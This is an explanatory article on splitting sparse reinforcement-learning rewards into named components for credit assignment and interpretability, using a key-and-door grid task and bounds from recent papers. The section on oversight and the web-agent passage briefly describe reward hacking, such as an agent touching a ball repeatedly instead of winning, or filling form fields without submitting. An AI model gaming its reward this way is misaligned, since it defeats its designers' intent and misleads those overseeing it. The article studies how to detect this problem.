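# Decomposing sparse rewards into interpretable components in reinforcement learning

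## Rewards, returns and what it means to decompose them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it changes its behaviour to increase its total reward, without being shown the right action. Engineers use the method to train programs that play games, control robots and, in recent years, answer questions in plain language.

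In many of these tasks, the reward is a single number that arrives rarely or only at the end of the task. A game ends in a win or a loss, and a long research report gets one grade. That number is enough to rank one attempt above another, but not to tell which part of an attempt was good. Decomposing a reward means splitting the number into parts that each represent something a person can name, such as picking up a key or citing a source.

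### An agent, a key and a door

An agent on a grid must fetch a key and then open a locked door elsewhere on the grid. It receives a reward of 1 when the door opens and 0 at every other step. The attempt, or episode, ends when the door opens or time runs out.

Tasks much like this one are standard tests in the field. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) uses one called Unlock, in which the agent must find a key in a two-room layout and unlock a door. According to the Farama Foundation's *Unlock* page, the reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), so an agent that uses half the allowed steps receives 0.55. A flat reward of 1 removes this bonus for speed and simplifies the arithmetic. A harder variant, described on the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, puts a goal square behind the door and gives no reward until the agent reaches it.

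The state $s$ is whatever about the situation matters for what happens next: where the agent stands, where the key and the door are, whether the agent holds the key. An action $a$ is one move, such as turning, stepping forward or picking something up. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule of behaviour, the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$. The return is the sum of rewards from some step to the end of the episode at step $T$:

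$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent picks up the key with its fifth action and opens the door with its tenth. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 1 counted from the tenth action, $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ from the fifth, and $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ from the first. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of $\gamma$ with a short corridor that has a reward at one end. At $\gamma = 0$, only the last step towards the goal has any value. At $\gamma = 1$, an agent in the middle of the corridor has no reason to prefer one direction, since it can always turn round and reach the goal eventually. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the shorter route is worth more.

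The Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

Some agents learn Q-values and take the action with the highest one. Others use a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly. After an episode, the algorithm makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the return that came with it. The simplest version weights every action in the episode by the same return, so a successful episode reinforces a pointless detour on the way to the key as much as the step that opened the door.

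In the door example, a line of code can check whether the door is open and assign a reward of 1. Many tasks have no such check, so developers train a reward model, a network that learns from human or other judgements to output a reward. Murphy describes a related case, MineCLIP, a network for the video game Minecraft. It learned from a large collection of videos paired with text, and it scores how well the last few frames of play match a written goal, such as shearing a sheep for its wool.

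### Sparse rewards and the assignment of credit

A reward is sparse when it is zero, or uninformative, for almost everything the agent does. Vastola and Rajan (2026) distinguish two kinds of sparsity in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*. Spatial sparsity means that few behaviours earn a high reward, and temporal sparsity means that the reward comes only after a long sequence of actions. Either can occur without the other. A single throw at a tiny target is spatially sparse, even though any reward is immediate. If a long walk is scored at the end by distance covered, the reward is temporally sparse but nearly every way of walking earns something. The key-and-door task is sparse in both senses, because few action sequences open the door and none of them earns anything before it opens.

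Counting how often rewards arrive can also mislead. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) argues that the usual notion of sparsity measures how frequent rewards are but ignores what an agent can learn from them. The researchers trained agents to find and remember an invisible path. When only success was rewarded, an agent built on a memory network called RetNet succeeded in 16% of test episodes. Adding a small reward for each step of progress along the path raised that to 75%. When the researchers gave rewards equally often, but for re-entering tiles the agent already knew, success fell to 7%. These rewards were also much smaller than the ones for progress, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the frequent but irrelevant reward did worse than the rare one, so anyone replacing a sparse reward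 with many small ones needs to explain what each is for.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions, or which aspects of behaviour, earned a reward. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from exploration with a key-and-door task similar to the one above. Exploration is the problem of reaching a first success, while credit assignment is the problem of identifying which decisions mattered once a success has occurred. In practice, failures of the two are hard to tell apart, because an agent that never opens the door may have failed at either. The survey also notes that picking up a key means little if the agent does not then open the door. The credit due to an action therefore depends on what the agent does afterwards, so a value for "picked up the key" holds only for a particular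 policy.

### Two directions of decomposition

The single reward of 1 in the key-and-door task can be split across features, between having the key and opening the door, or across time, among the ten steps. The table shows the same successful episode under several schemes. The shares of 0.4 and 0.6 are arbitrary.

| Scheme | Step 5 (key) | Step 10 (door) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
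| Split across features | 0 | 0.4 for the key + 0.6 for the door | 1 |
| Split across time | 0.4, unlabelled | 0.6, unlabelled | 1 |
| Split both ways | 0.4 for the key | 0.6 for the door | 1 |
| Bonus on top of the original | 0.2 for the key | 1 | 1.2 |

A split across features keeps the reward at the same time step and labels its parts. A split across time, or reward redistribution, replaces the late reward with smaller ones at earlier steps that add up to the same return. The return must stay the same in failed episodes too. An agent that takes the key but never reaches the door earned 0 under the original reward, so a scheme that gave it 0.4 for the key must subtract 0.4 before the episode ends. Discounting also makes the return depend on when rewards arrive. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving 0.4 of the reward from step 10 to step 5 raises the return from the start from about 0.39 to about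 0.49, unless the scheme corrects for it. The bonus in the last row is not a split, because it changes the total.

People who train language models call a single number for the whole episode an outcome reward, and a number for each step a process reward. A process reward divides the reward over time but does not separate features. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, point out that if a model makes a wrong tool call and reasons from a wrong premise in the same step, one score for that step merges the two mistakes.

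In Terzolo and colleagues' main example, two attempts at a simulated science experiment both end with a reward of 0.4. In one, the agent fails to gather the materials, and in the other it gathers them correctly but misreads the result. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method, compares each attempt's reward with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. It therefore treats these two attempts identically and applies the same correction to every word the model produced, so the steps that gathered the right materials get the same correction as the misreading. Terzolo and colleagues instead divide the reward first among named skills and then among steps, and they require the skills' shares to add up to the original reward.

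### Why Q-values split the same way

The split across features has a simple mathematical form, the additive decomposition. It writes the reward as a sum of reward components, one for each feature $c$ in some set $C$:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a)$$

Each component has its own Q-value, the return the agent can expect from that component alone. For a fixed policy these component Q-values add up to the full Q-value, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

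$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \sum_{c} R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R_c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{c} Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

Here the expectation starts from state $s$ and action $a$, and every component uses the same discount factor. Suppose the scheme gives 0.4 for the key and 0.6 for the door, and the policy always walks the ten-step route. At the first step the key component is $0.4 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.26$ and the door component is $0.6 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.23$, for a total value of 0.49. Just after the pickup, the key component has dropped to zero and the door component has risen to 0.39. The total shows only a fall from 0.49 to 0.39, while the components show that the agent has collected one reward and is closer to the other.

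Component values add up to the value of the total reward only if they are all computed for the same fixed policy. Suppose a room has a red door and a blue door, and opening either one gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The best policy for each door earns 1, but no single policy can earn 2. An algorithm that evaluates each component under its own best policy can therefore overestimate the return that any agent could collect.

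Decomposition by reward type is compatible with decomposition over time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) describes its split by reward type as "orthogonal and complementary" to the split over time.

### Where components come from

The components most commonly come from a designer. Often the designer has already written the reward as a sum, and the software passes on only the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues cite Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing whose reward includes a crash penalty, a bonus for landing safely, the fuel costs of the main and side engines, and a term that guides the craft towards the pad. They also cite the video game Dota 2, where a reward function for training agents summed more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. Showing the agent these terms separately does not change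 its objective.

A designer can also write components that were never in the reward. For a version of the Door Key task, *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) gives the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door, 1 for reaching the goal and 0.01 for each square of progress towards the next subgoal. Each term is easy to understand, but the sum is a new reward, and adding terms like these can change which policy is best. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the discounted change in some function $\Phi$ of the state as the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, which leaves the optimal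 policy unchanged.

Components can also be learned. The environment then supplies only the total, and an algorithm has to infer the components from many episodes. The rewards may not determine a unique split. In the key-and-door task, the agent always holds the key when the door opens, so a 0.4/0.6 split and a 0.1/0.9 split fit the rewards equally well. Some methods combine hand design with learning. Terzolo and colleagues write the list of skills by hand, have the model being trained grade its own attempts, and use those grades to set each skill's share.

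The remaining source is a trained reward model. It outputs a number that isn't built from explicit terms, but researchers can search the internal activity that produces the number for features a person would recognise. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a few active features out of many, which people then try to name. These components describe what the reward model has learned to respond to, which may differ from what its developers asked for.

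### What people want from them

Work on separate values for separate rewards goes back at least to 2003, when Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave each reward to its own sub-agent and chose the action with the highest summed value. In some cases, each sub-agent could then ignore much of the full problem. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, write that such early work aimed to speed up learning, whereas they wanted to show people why an agent prefers one action to another. For example, if a racing agent swerves, its overall Q-values show that it rated swerving higher than the alternatives, but component values are needed to show whether it expected to gain ground or avoid a crash.

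Another reason to decompose rewards is oversight. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people who don't understand how an agent works find it hard to intervene when they need to or to trust that it will act safely. The football agent is a mild case of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in ways the designers did not intend. Its total score could look excellent for a long time. A column labelled "ball contact" that supplied nearly all of that score would reveal the problem, provided the label accurately described what the component measures.

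All of these uses depend on the reward having parts worth naming. In Lunar Lander, the source code defines those parts. When the reward is a single 1 at the end of an episode, or the output of a large network, it is an open question whether such parts exist, whether anyone can find them, and whether finding them helps an agent or its overseers.

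## Why sparse rewards are hard to learn from

An agent can fail at the key-and-door task for three reasons. The first is a failure of exploration, in which the agent never opens the door, so every episode returns 0 and no attempt scores better than another. The second is a failure of credit assignment across steps, in which the agent opens the door but doesn't identify which of its ten moves mattered. The third is a failure of credit assignment across features. The agent may identify the fifth move as important but not that picking up the key was what mattered, because it was also standing by the left wall and facing north on that move.

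Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. For example, if the reward of 1 for opening the door is split into 0.4 for the key and 0.6 for the door, but both parts are still given only when the door opens, an agent that has never opened the door learns nothing new.

### Waiting for a first success

Suppose a door opens only after one exact sequence of $n$ moves, and the agent picks each move at random from four actions. Its chance of success in an episode is $(1/4)^n$, so it needs $4^n$ episodes on average to succeed for the first time.

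| Moves in the sequence | Expected episodes | Time at 1,000 episodes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 10 | about 1.05 million | 17 minutes |
| 15 | about 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |

These figures are averages, so some agents take longer. Except for very short sequences, an agent has a 37% chance of never having succeeded after $4^n$ episodes, and it needs about three times as many episodes for a 95% chance of success. Most real tasks are easier because many action sequences reach the goal. If $k$ of the $4^n$ sequences work, the expected wait falls to $4^n/k$ episodes. The wait still grows exponentially with task length if the share of working sequences shrinks by a constant factor with each added step.

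A reward partway through a task can greatly reduce the number of episodes an agent needs. Suppose the agent in the ten-move task also receives a reward after the first five correct moves, and can repeat those moves reliably once it has found them. It then needs about 1,024 episodes for each half, or 2,048 in total instead of a million. With a reward after every correct move, it needs about four tries per move, or 40 episodes. This reduction depends on the agent receiving the intermediate reward even in episodes where it fails the full task.

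Random moves are also a poor way to search. An agent that keeps track of what it has tried can do far better if it can see how far along the sequence it is. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) studies a learner that lacks this information and sees only the total reward of each episode, not the states and actions it passed through. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the learner's losses must grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

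Regularities in the reward function can also help. According to *What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an agent that can't assume any such regularity needs a number of samples at least proportional to the number of state–action pairs. The paper's method treats the reward as a table, with states as rows and actions as columns, and assumes that a few broad patterns plus a few exceptions describe most of it. Where that assumption looks weak, the algorithm leaves the missing entries blank and goes back to exploring.

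Language models start from a better position than an agent that moves at random, since they already answer some questions correctly, but they meet the same obstacle on the questions they never get right. Under GRPO, if every attempt at a question scores 0, none differs from the group's average, so the reward gives the model no direction in which to change. The model's behaviour on those questions can still change as it learns from others. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and found that as each model concentrated on the answers that had earned reward, it also tried fewer distinct answers on the problems it had not solved. Eventually each had solved fewer of the training problems than the original model did with the same number of attempts.

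Song and colleagues also made the search manageable by counting how often the models tried each final answer. There are too many possible chains of reasoning to try them all, but the models produced fewer than 50 distinct final answers per problem on average. A bonus for rarely tried answers, which shrank as $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ tries, helped the models solve more training problems. Their scores on new problems improved consistently only when the researchers also penalised answers that the model had tried too often.

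### A pursuit task with an exact solution

The table above ties the length of a task to the rarity of success, because every extra move is one more chance to go wrong. Vastola and Rajan separate the two in a model simple enough to solve with equations. An agent moves through a space of $D$ dimensions and tries to finish on a target. At the start of the episode it commits to $M$ velocities $u_0, \dots, u_{M-1}$, one for each time step of length $\Delta t$. Its endpoint is $x = \sum_t u_t \Delta t$, the target's final position is $f$, and the return is

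$$G = -\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\lVert u_t\rVert^2\,\Delta t \;+\; g\left(\frac{\kappa}{2\pi}\right)^{D/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert x-f\rVert^2\right)$$

The return is the sum of two components. The effort component penalizes the agent for speed at every step, with a weight set by $\alpha$. The target component has overall size $g$ and depends only on where the agent ends up. The parameter $\kappa$ controls spatial sparsity, because the agent must finish within about $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$ of the target to receive much reward. The target component is also sparse in time because the agent receives it only at the end of the episode.

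The agent learns by policy gradient. In the simplest version the target stays in one place, and the agent learns an average endpoint $b$ while random exploration scatters its actual endpoints around $b$. The speed of learning depends on what Vastola and Rajan call the hitting probability. If the scatter is the same in every direction, with variance $\sigma^2$, it is

$$p_{\text{hit}}(b) = \left(\frac{\tilde\beta}{2\pi}\right)^{D/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\tilde\beta}{2}\lVert b-f\rVert^2\right),\qquad \frac{1}{\tilde\beta} = \frac{1}{\kappa}+\sigma^2$$

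Strictly, this is a probability density. $1/\sqrt{\tilde\beta}$ acts as the target's effective width, which exploration increases. Each update moves $b$ towards the target by an amount proportional to the remaining gap times $p_{\text{hit}}$.

That product explains the exponential slowdown. Let $E = \tilde\beta\lVert b-f\rVert^2$ be the squared gap measured in effective widths. If the effort cost is small, $E$ shrinks at a rate proportional to $E\,e^{-E/2}$. Close to the target, the exponential factor is near 1 and $E$ falls by a steady fraction per unit of training. The factor is about 0.14 at two widths from the target, 0.0003 at four, and 0.000000015 at six. The time to learn from a large initial value $E_0$ grows roughly as $e^{E_0/2}/E_0$, so an agent that starts six widths away needs about 9,000 times as long as one that starts four away.

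The number of dimensions $D$ affects the learning time through the same exponent. If the agent is initially off by a typical distance $d_0$ along each axis, the squared distances add up to give $E_0 = \tilde\beta D d_0^2$. Adding dimensions also spreads the random endpoints through a larger volume. With an effective width of 1 and a typical distance of 2 along each axis, each additional dimension multiplies the learning time by about 18, apart from a small correction.

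The number of time steps $M$ has no such effect. The target component depends only on the endpoint, so it changes every velocity in the same direction, and ten small changes move the endpoint as far as one large change. An extra move in the key-and-door sequence makes success four times less likely, but an extra step in the pursuit task does not narrow the target. In simulations with 500 random starts, in one and two dimensions, learning time hardly changed with $M$.

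Some of this independence comes from modelling choices. Vastola and Rajan scale the starting velocities so that the initial spread of endpoints does not depend on $M$, and they multiply the learning rate by $M$. Without that multiplication, learning time would grow in proportion to the number of steps, which is still far slower than exponential growth. They also take the limit of very many episodes and very small updates, in which all randomness in the updates averages out. This last choice matters most for credit assignment because it removes a difficulty that finite training runs have. In a finite run, the update to one step also depends on random variation in every other step, so an agent needs many episodes to isolate that step's own effect.

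Temporal sparsity does produce a later phase of refinement. In a simulation with ten steps, the agent first learned to reach the target by a crooked path, then straightened it. Once the endpoint is right, only the effort component, which is weak, distinguishes a direct route from a wandering one. The path still improves by a steady fraction per unit of training, however many steps there are.

Wider exploration can avoid the exponential dependence on distance. In the best schedule Vastola and Rajan derive, the agent explores along the line between its average endpoint and the target, just enough to keep the gap at about one effective width. Learning time then grows with the cube of the initial distance, although it remains exponential in the number of dimensions. But the schedule requires knowing the direction of the target, which the agent is trying to learn.

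Variation in the task can have a similar effect without anyone designing it. In the fuller version of the model, the agent observes features of the state, such as the target's velocity, and the target's position depends on them. The features differ from one episode to the next, so an agent that responds to them wrongly misses by a different amount each time and sometimes lands close to the target by luck. Let $W$ be the weights that translate features into an endpoint, $W^f$ their correct values and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features. The effective target size is then the matrix

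$$V = \tilde B^{-1} + (W-W^f)\,\Sigma\,(W-W^f)^{\top}$$

where $\tilde B^{-1}$ is the size without features. Wrong weights therefore enlarge the target. If the average endpoint is more than one width away, the gradient first drives the relevant weights further from their correct values, until the gap is again about one effective width. The agent then hits the target often enough to correct its average endpoint, and the learning time grows polynomially with the initial distance. The derivation assumes that the features vary a great deal, so that the weights learn much faster than the average does. Under that assumption, a task with more to learn is faster to learn.

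The agent in this model cannot react to what happens during an episode, and each time step has its own parameters. Vastola and Rajan do not claim that their result holds in every environment. A robot's or game-playing agent's earlier actions affect the situations it faces later, and long tasks of this kind usually have more ways to fail.

### When a total is nearly as good as a reward per step

In the pursuit task, the target component does not exist until the agent stops, so the agent cannot receive it earlier. Other tasks have a reward at each step, and the agent can see each one (process rewards) or only their total (outcome rewards). Step-by-step labels from people are expensive, so it matters in practice how much an agent loses by seeing only the total.

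Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, each $H$ steps long and labelled only with its total reward $R$. They fit a reward for each step so that the sums match the totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r}\sum_{\text{episodes}}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2$$

An ordinary learning algorithm can then use $\hat r$ in place of the missing step rewards. But errors in $\hat r$ can cancel within an episode. For example, $\hat r$ might be 0.3 too high for the key and 0.3 too low for the door. The total would then be right on every recorded episode but wrong for a new policy that combines these steps differently.

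How bad this can be depends on how well the recordings cover what the new policy does. One measure compares whole episodes: how much more likely is a given episode under the new policy than in the data? Consider a corridor of ten rooms where any of four actions leads to the next room, and suppose the recordings come from random moves. A policy that always picks one particular action in each room produces its episode with certainty, while the random moves produce it once in $4^{10}$ attempts, so the ratio is about a million. A gentler measure compares single state–action pairs, and there the ratio is only 4. Writing $d_h(s,a)$ for the chance of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$, this measure is

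$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\text{new policy}}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

Jia and colleagues prove that the less demanding measure, $C_{\text{sa}}$, is enough to bound the error in a policy's estimated value. For returns between 0 and 1 and $n$ recorded episodes, this error is at most of the order of $H^{3/2}\sqrt{C_{\text{sa}}/n}$, with a logarithmic factor for the number of candidate reward functions.

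Fitted rewards can rank policies correctly even when they credit the wrong steps, because different episodes pass through the same states. Suppose two routes lead into a room and two lead out, and the recordings contain all four combinations. If the fitted reward is 0.3 too high on one route in and correct on the other, the reward on a given route out would have to be 0.3 too low in one combination and correct in the other for the totals to match, which is impossible. The errors can cancel only if they are the same for every route in and opposite for every route out, and then they also cancel for a new combination. The fitted rewards can therefore be useful for training but misleading as an explanation of which steps earned the reward.

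If the agent can also return to any point in an episode and continue from there, it can turn outcomes directly into process rewards. Jia and colleagues show that rewarding each action by its advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the policy's own choices in that state, leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Using the Q-values themselves as rewards can lead to a worse policy.

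Learning from totals still takes more data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) analyzes tasks of $H$ steps with step rewards between 0 and 1. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, an agent with good coverage needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ recorded episodes, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Earlier work gives a lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when each step carries its own reward. In a task of 100 steps, the difference is a factor of 100 if a method with step rewards attains its lower bound. The paper's hardest case is a simple chain with one state per step and two actions, so the need for extra episodes comes from compressing $H$ rewards into one number, not from exploration.

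An agent that gathers its own data faces the further problem of reaching informative states. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, express the difficulty of this with a quantity called coverability. Imagine choosing, for each step $h$, the best possible distribution $\mu_h$ of recorded states and actions, one that serves every policy $\pi$ under consideration as well as any single distribution can. Coverability is the worst ratio that remains:

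$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\;\max_{h,\pi}\;\max_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

Coverability is small when different policies pass through the same few situations. Suppose the state in the exact-sequence task shows only whether the moves so far are correct. Each step then has two states and four actions, so coverability is at most 8, however long the sequence is.

Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that learns from outcome rewards in about $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $d$ measures the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions. This number grows polynomially, whereas a random mover needs $4^n$ episodes. The algorithm is optimistic: among the reward and value functions that fit the data reasonably well, it favours those that predict a high return, then tests the prediction by acting on it. It fits both functions jointly, because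 fitting the step rewards first and planning afterwards can leave the agent permanently on an inferior policy. The result requires that the candidate functions include good approximations to the true ones. The bound is within a factor of about $H$ of a comparable bound for an algorithm that sees every step's reward.

### When the total hides what the steps reveal

Chen and colleagues also construct a task with only two steps in which outcome rewards are exponentially worse. The agent first picks a direction $a$, a unit vector in $d$ dimensions, from a large fixed set. One direction in the set, $v$, is the right one, and the agent does not know which. The chosen direction becomes the next state, and the second action has no effect. With $\langle a,v\rangle$ for the alignment between the chosen and the right direction (1 if they are the same), the average rewards are

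$$R_1 = \tfrac13\big[\max(\langle a,v\rangle - c,\,0)+\langle a,v\rangle+1\big],\qquad R_2=\tfrac13\big[1-\langle a,v\rangle\big]$$

The constant $c$ is at least as large as the alignment of every wrong direction in the set. Adding the two rewards cancels the alignment terms. The table shows the result for $c = 2/3$.

| Alignment with the right direction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
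| −0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

An agent that sees only the total gets 0.67 for every wrong guess, however close. It has to try the directions one after another, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. In 100 dimensions the construction allows about 600 million of them. An agent that sees the reward at step 2 can tell how close each guess was. If the rewards were exact, it could find the right direction with a few guesses per dimension. With noisy rewards it needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The exponential search required when only the total is visible does not conflict with the polynomial bound, because in this task every direction leads to its own state and coverability is also exponentially large.

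The argument also holds when the two rewards arrive at the same time. If they had separate labels, such as "progress" and "cost", an agent that saw the labels would find the direction quickly, whereas it would have to search without guidance if it saw only the sum. Separating rewards therefore helps assign credit across features as much as across steps.

A total can lose information through cancellation, or because the outcome is all-or-nothing, which means it is 1 only if every step succeeds. An all-or-nothing outcome is the product of the step results, whereas the earlier bounds assumed a sum. Ren and Xie prove that an agent learning from recordings may then need on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even if the recordings contain every individual action often enough. For example, a lock might have 20 switches, each of which must be up or down. If an agent learns from recordings of random settings,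 their bound implies that it needs more than 260,000 recordings to come within 1/8 of the best expected score, because almost all of them have the same label of 0. If each switch had its own light to show whether its setting was right, one recording would reveal the whole combination.

The key-and-door task resembles the lock, since a key without a door earns no reward. If the state included whether all the steps so far were correct, the reward could again be written as a sum over steps, with only the last step rewarded. But random recordings would then almost never contain the states near the end, so the coverage ratio $C_{\text{sa}}$ would be exponentially large and learning would still be hard.

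A third loss occurs when people judge long stretches of behaviour with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and give the agent one signal per segment. They measure regret, the total reward an agent forgoes during training compared with the best policy. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down signals, their bound on regret contains the factor

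$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and a lower bound shows that an exponential factor of nearly this size is unavoidable. For 100 steps and a maximum reward of 0.5, the factor is about 70 billion with one signal per episode and about 12 with ten. The cause is saturation. In their model a segment worth 10 gets a thumbs-up with probability 0.99995 and a segment worth 9 with probability 0.99988, so the signal hardly distinguishes them. Shorter segments worth 1.0 and 0.9 get a thumbs-up with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.71, a difference that shows up after far fewer trials.

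Du and colleagues find that the number of segments hardly matters when each signal is instead the sum of the rewards in the segment. More segments give more observations, but each covers a smaller part of the episode, and these two effects cancel when estimating the total. In their experiments, regret fell steeply with more segments under thumbs-up feedback but stayed almost flat under summed feedback.

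Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend both findings to large state spaces in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode based on what happened in it. In their analysis of thumbs-up feedback, choosing the cuts this way brought no substantial gain, and equal segments gave the best bound. Cutting an episode when the agent picks up the key may make the feedback easier to read, but this analysis gives no reason to expect faster learning.

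Summed feedback does no harm here but makes learning very hard in Chen and colleagues' two-step construction, because the reward functions differ. Du and colleagues assume a limited number of states and actions, each with its own unknown reward, and Liu and colleagues assume a limited number of unknown weights. Each sum of rewards therefore gives a linear equation in the unknowns, and enough equations determine how much reward any policy will get. In the two-step construction, the linear parts cancel, leaving only the spike at the correct answer.

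### Why a harmless delay and an exponential cost are compatible

Vastola and Rajan conclude that temporal sparsity is comparatively benign, while Chen and colleagues prove that withholding step rewards can make learning require exponentially many episodes. Both results hold because they cover different cases, so delayed rewards can be hard to learn from but are not always. Vastola and Rajan study the average behaviour of one learning rule in one simple model as the number of steps varies. Chen and colleagues keep the number of steps at two, choose the least favourable reward functions, and bound what any algorithm could achieve from noisy episodes.

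Both analyses attribute the difficulty to spatial sparsity rather than delay. The two-step task delays the reward by only one step, but its total reward is flat except at one of exponentially many directions, an extreme case of spatial sparsity. The individual step rewards have a slope that leads towards the answer, and adding them together flattens it. The target component in the pursuit task is not a sum of such rewards, so the agent loses nothing by waiting for it.

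To estimate how much a decomposition would help on a particular task, it is useful to ask whether the parts of the reward vary in ways that the total does not. The number of steps before the reward is a poor guide to this.

### What a decomposition could relieve

A decomposition can help an agent find its first reward only if some components give reward in episodes that fail overall. If it only splits the success reward into parts, every failed episode still receives zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, describes problems with two ways of rewarding steps for agents that use websites. When developers reward each step independently, an agent may keep filling in form fields and never submit the form. When they reward steps only if the whole task succeeds, an agent that always fails still receives nothing. The guide recommends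 rewarding progress that a program has verified in the state of the website, and making only secondary rewards, such as those for efficiency, conditional on success.

Knowing the subtasks in advance can also reduce the amount of exploration needed. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) analyses sparse-reward tasks that are already divided into subproblems. Its bound on the number of samples is smaller than the bound for the undivided task by a factor that grows with the number of states. An agent that had to discover the division itself would need additional samples to do so.

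Decomposing the reward can improve credit assignment across steps by anything from nothing to an exponential factor. The gain is small if the agent receives exact sums and the reward is simple, and large if the parts cancel, multiply or saturate when combined into the total. The large gains all come from observing the parts separately. An algorithm that computes the parts from the total cannot recover information lost in combining them, though it may make better use of what remains.

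Named components most directly address the problem of assigning credit across features. Here too, an agent that has only the total must see the features vary independently. If one report with good sources and a good argument scores 0.7, and another with equally good sources and a poor argument scores 0.4, the better argument was worth 0.3, assuming that the parts add up. Ren and Xie define a coefficient for the same problem across steps. It divides the squared difference between two candidate sets of step rewards by the squared difference between the outcomes they predict, and takes the largest value over all pairs of candidates. For the key and the door, the coefficient is infinite because different splits fit the rewards equally well, so the agent cannot tell which split is right, however many episodes it sees.

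## When a reward can be written as a sum of named features

Every reward is a sum of components in infinitely many ways. A reward $r$ equals $r/2 + r/2$, and it also equals $r + 0$. More generally, for any function $h$ of the state and action,

$$r(s,a) = \big[r(s,a)-h(s,a)\big] + h(s,a)$$

The function $h$ could be the number of the agent's grid square, and the two terms would still add up to the reward at every step. Someone could also label half of the reward "key" and the other half "door", and the total would still be correct. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the labels are accurate, so methods that learn components from data need extra criteria to exclude such splits.

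Labels become meaningful if each component can depend only on the feature it is named after. A component called "key" must then depend only on whether the agent holds the key. The 0.4 for the key in the ten-step example fails this condition because the agent receives it only when the door opens.

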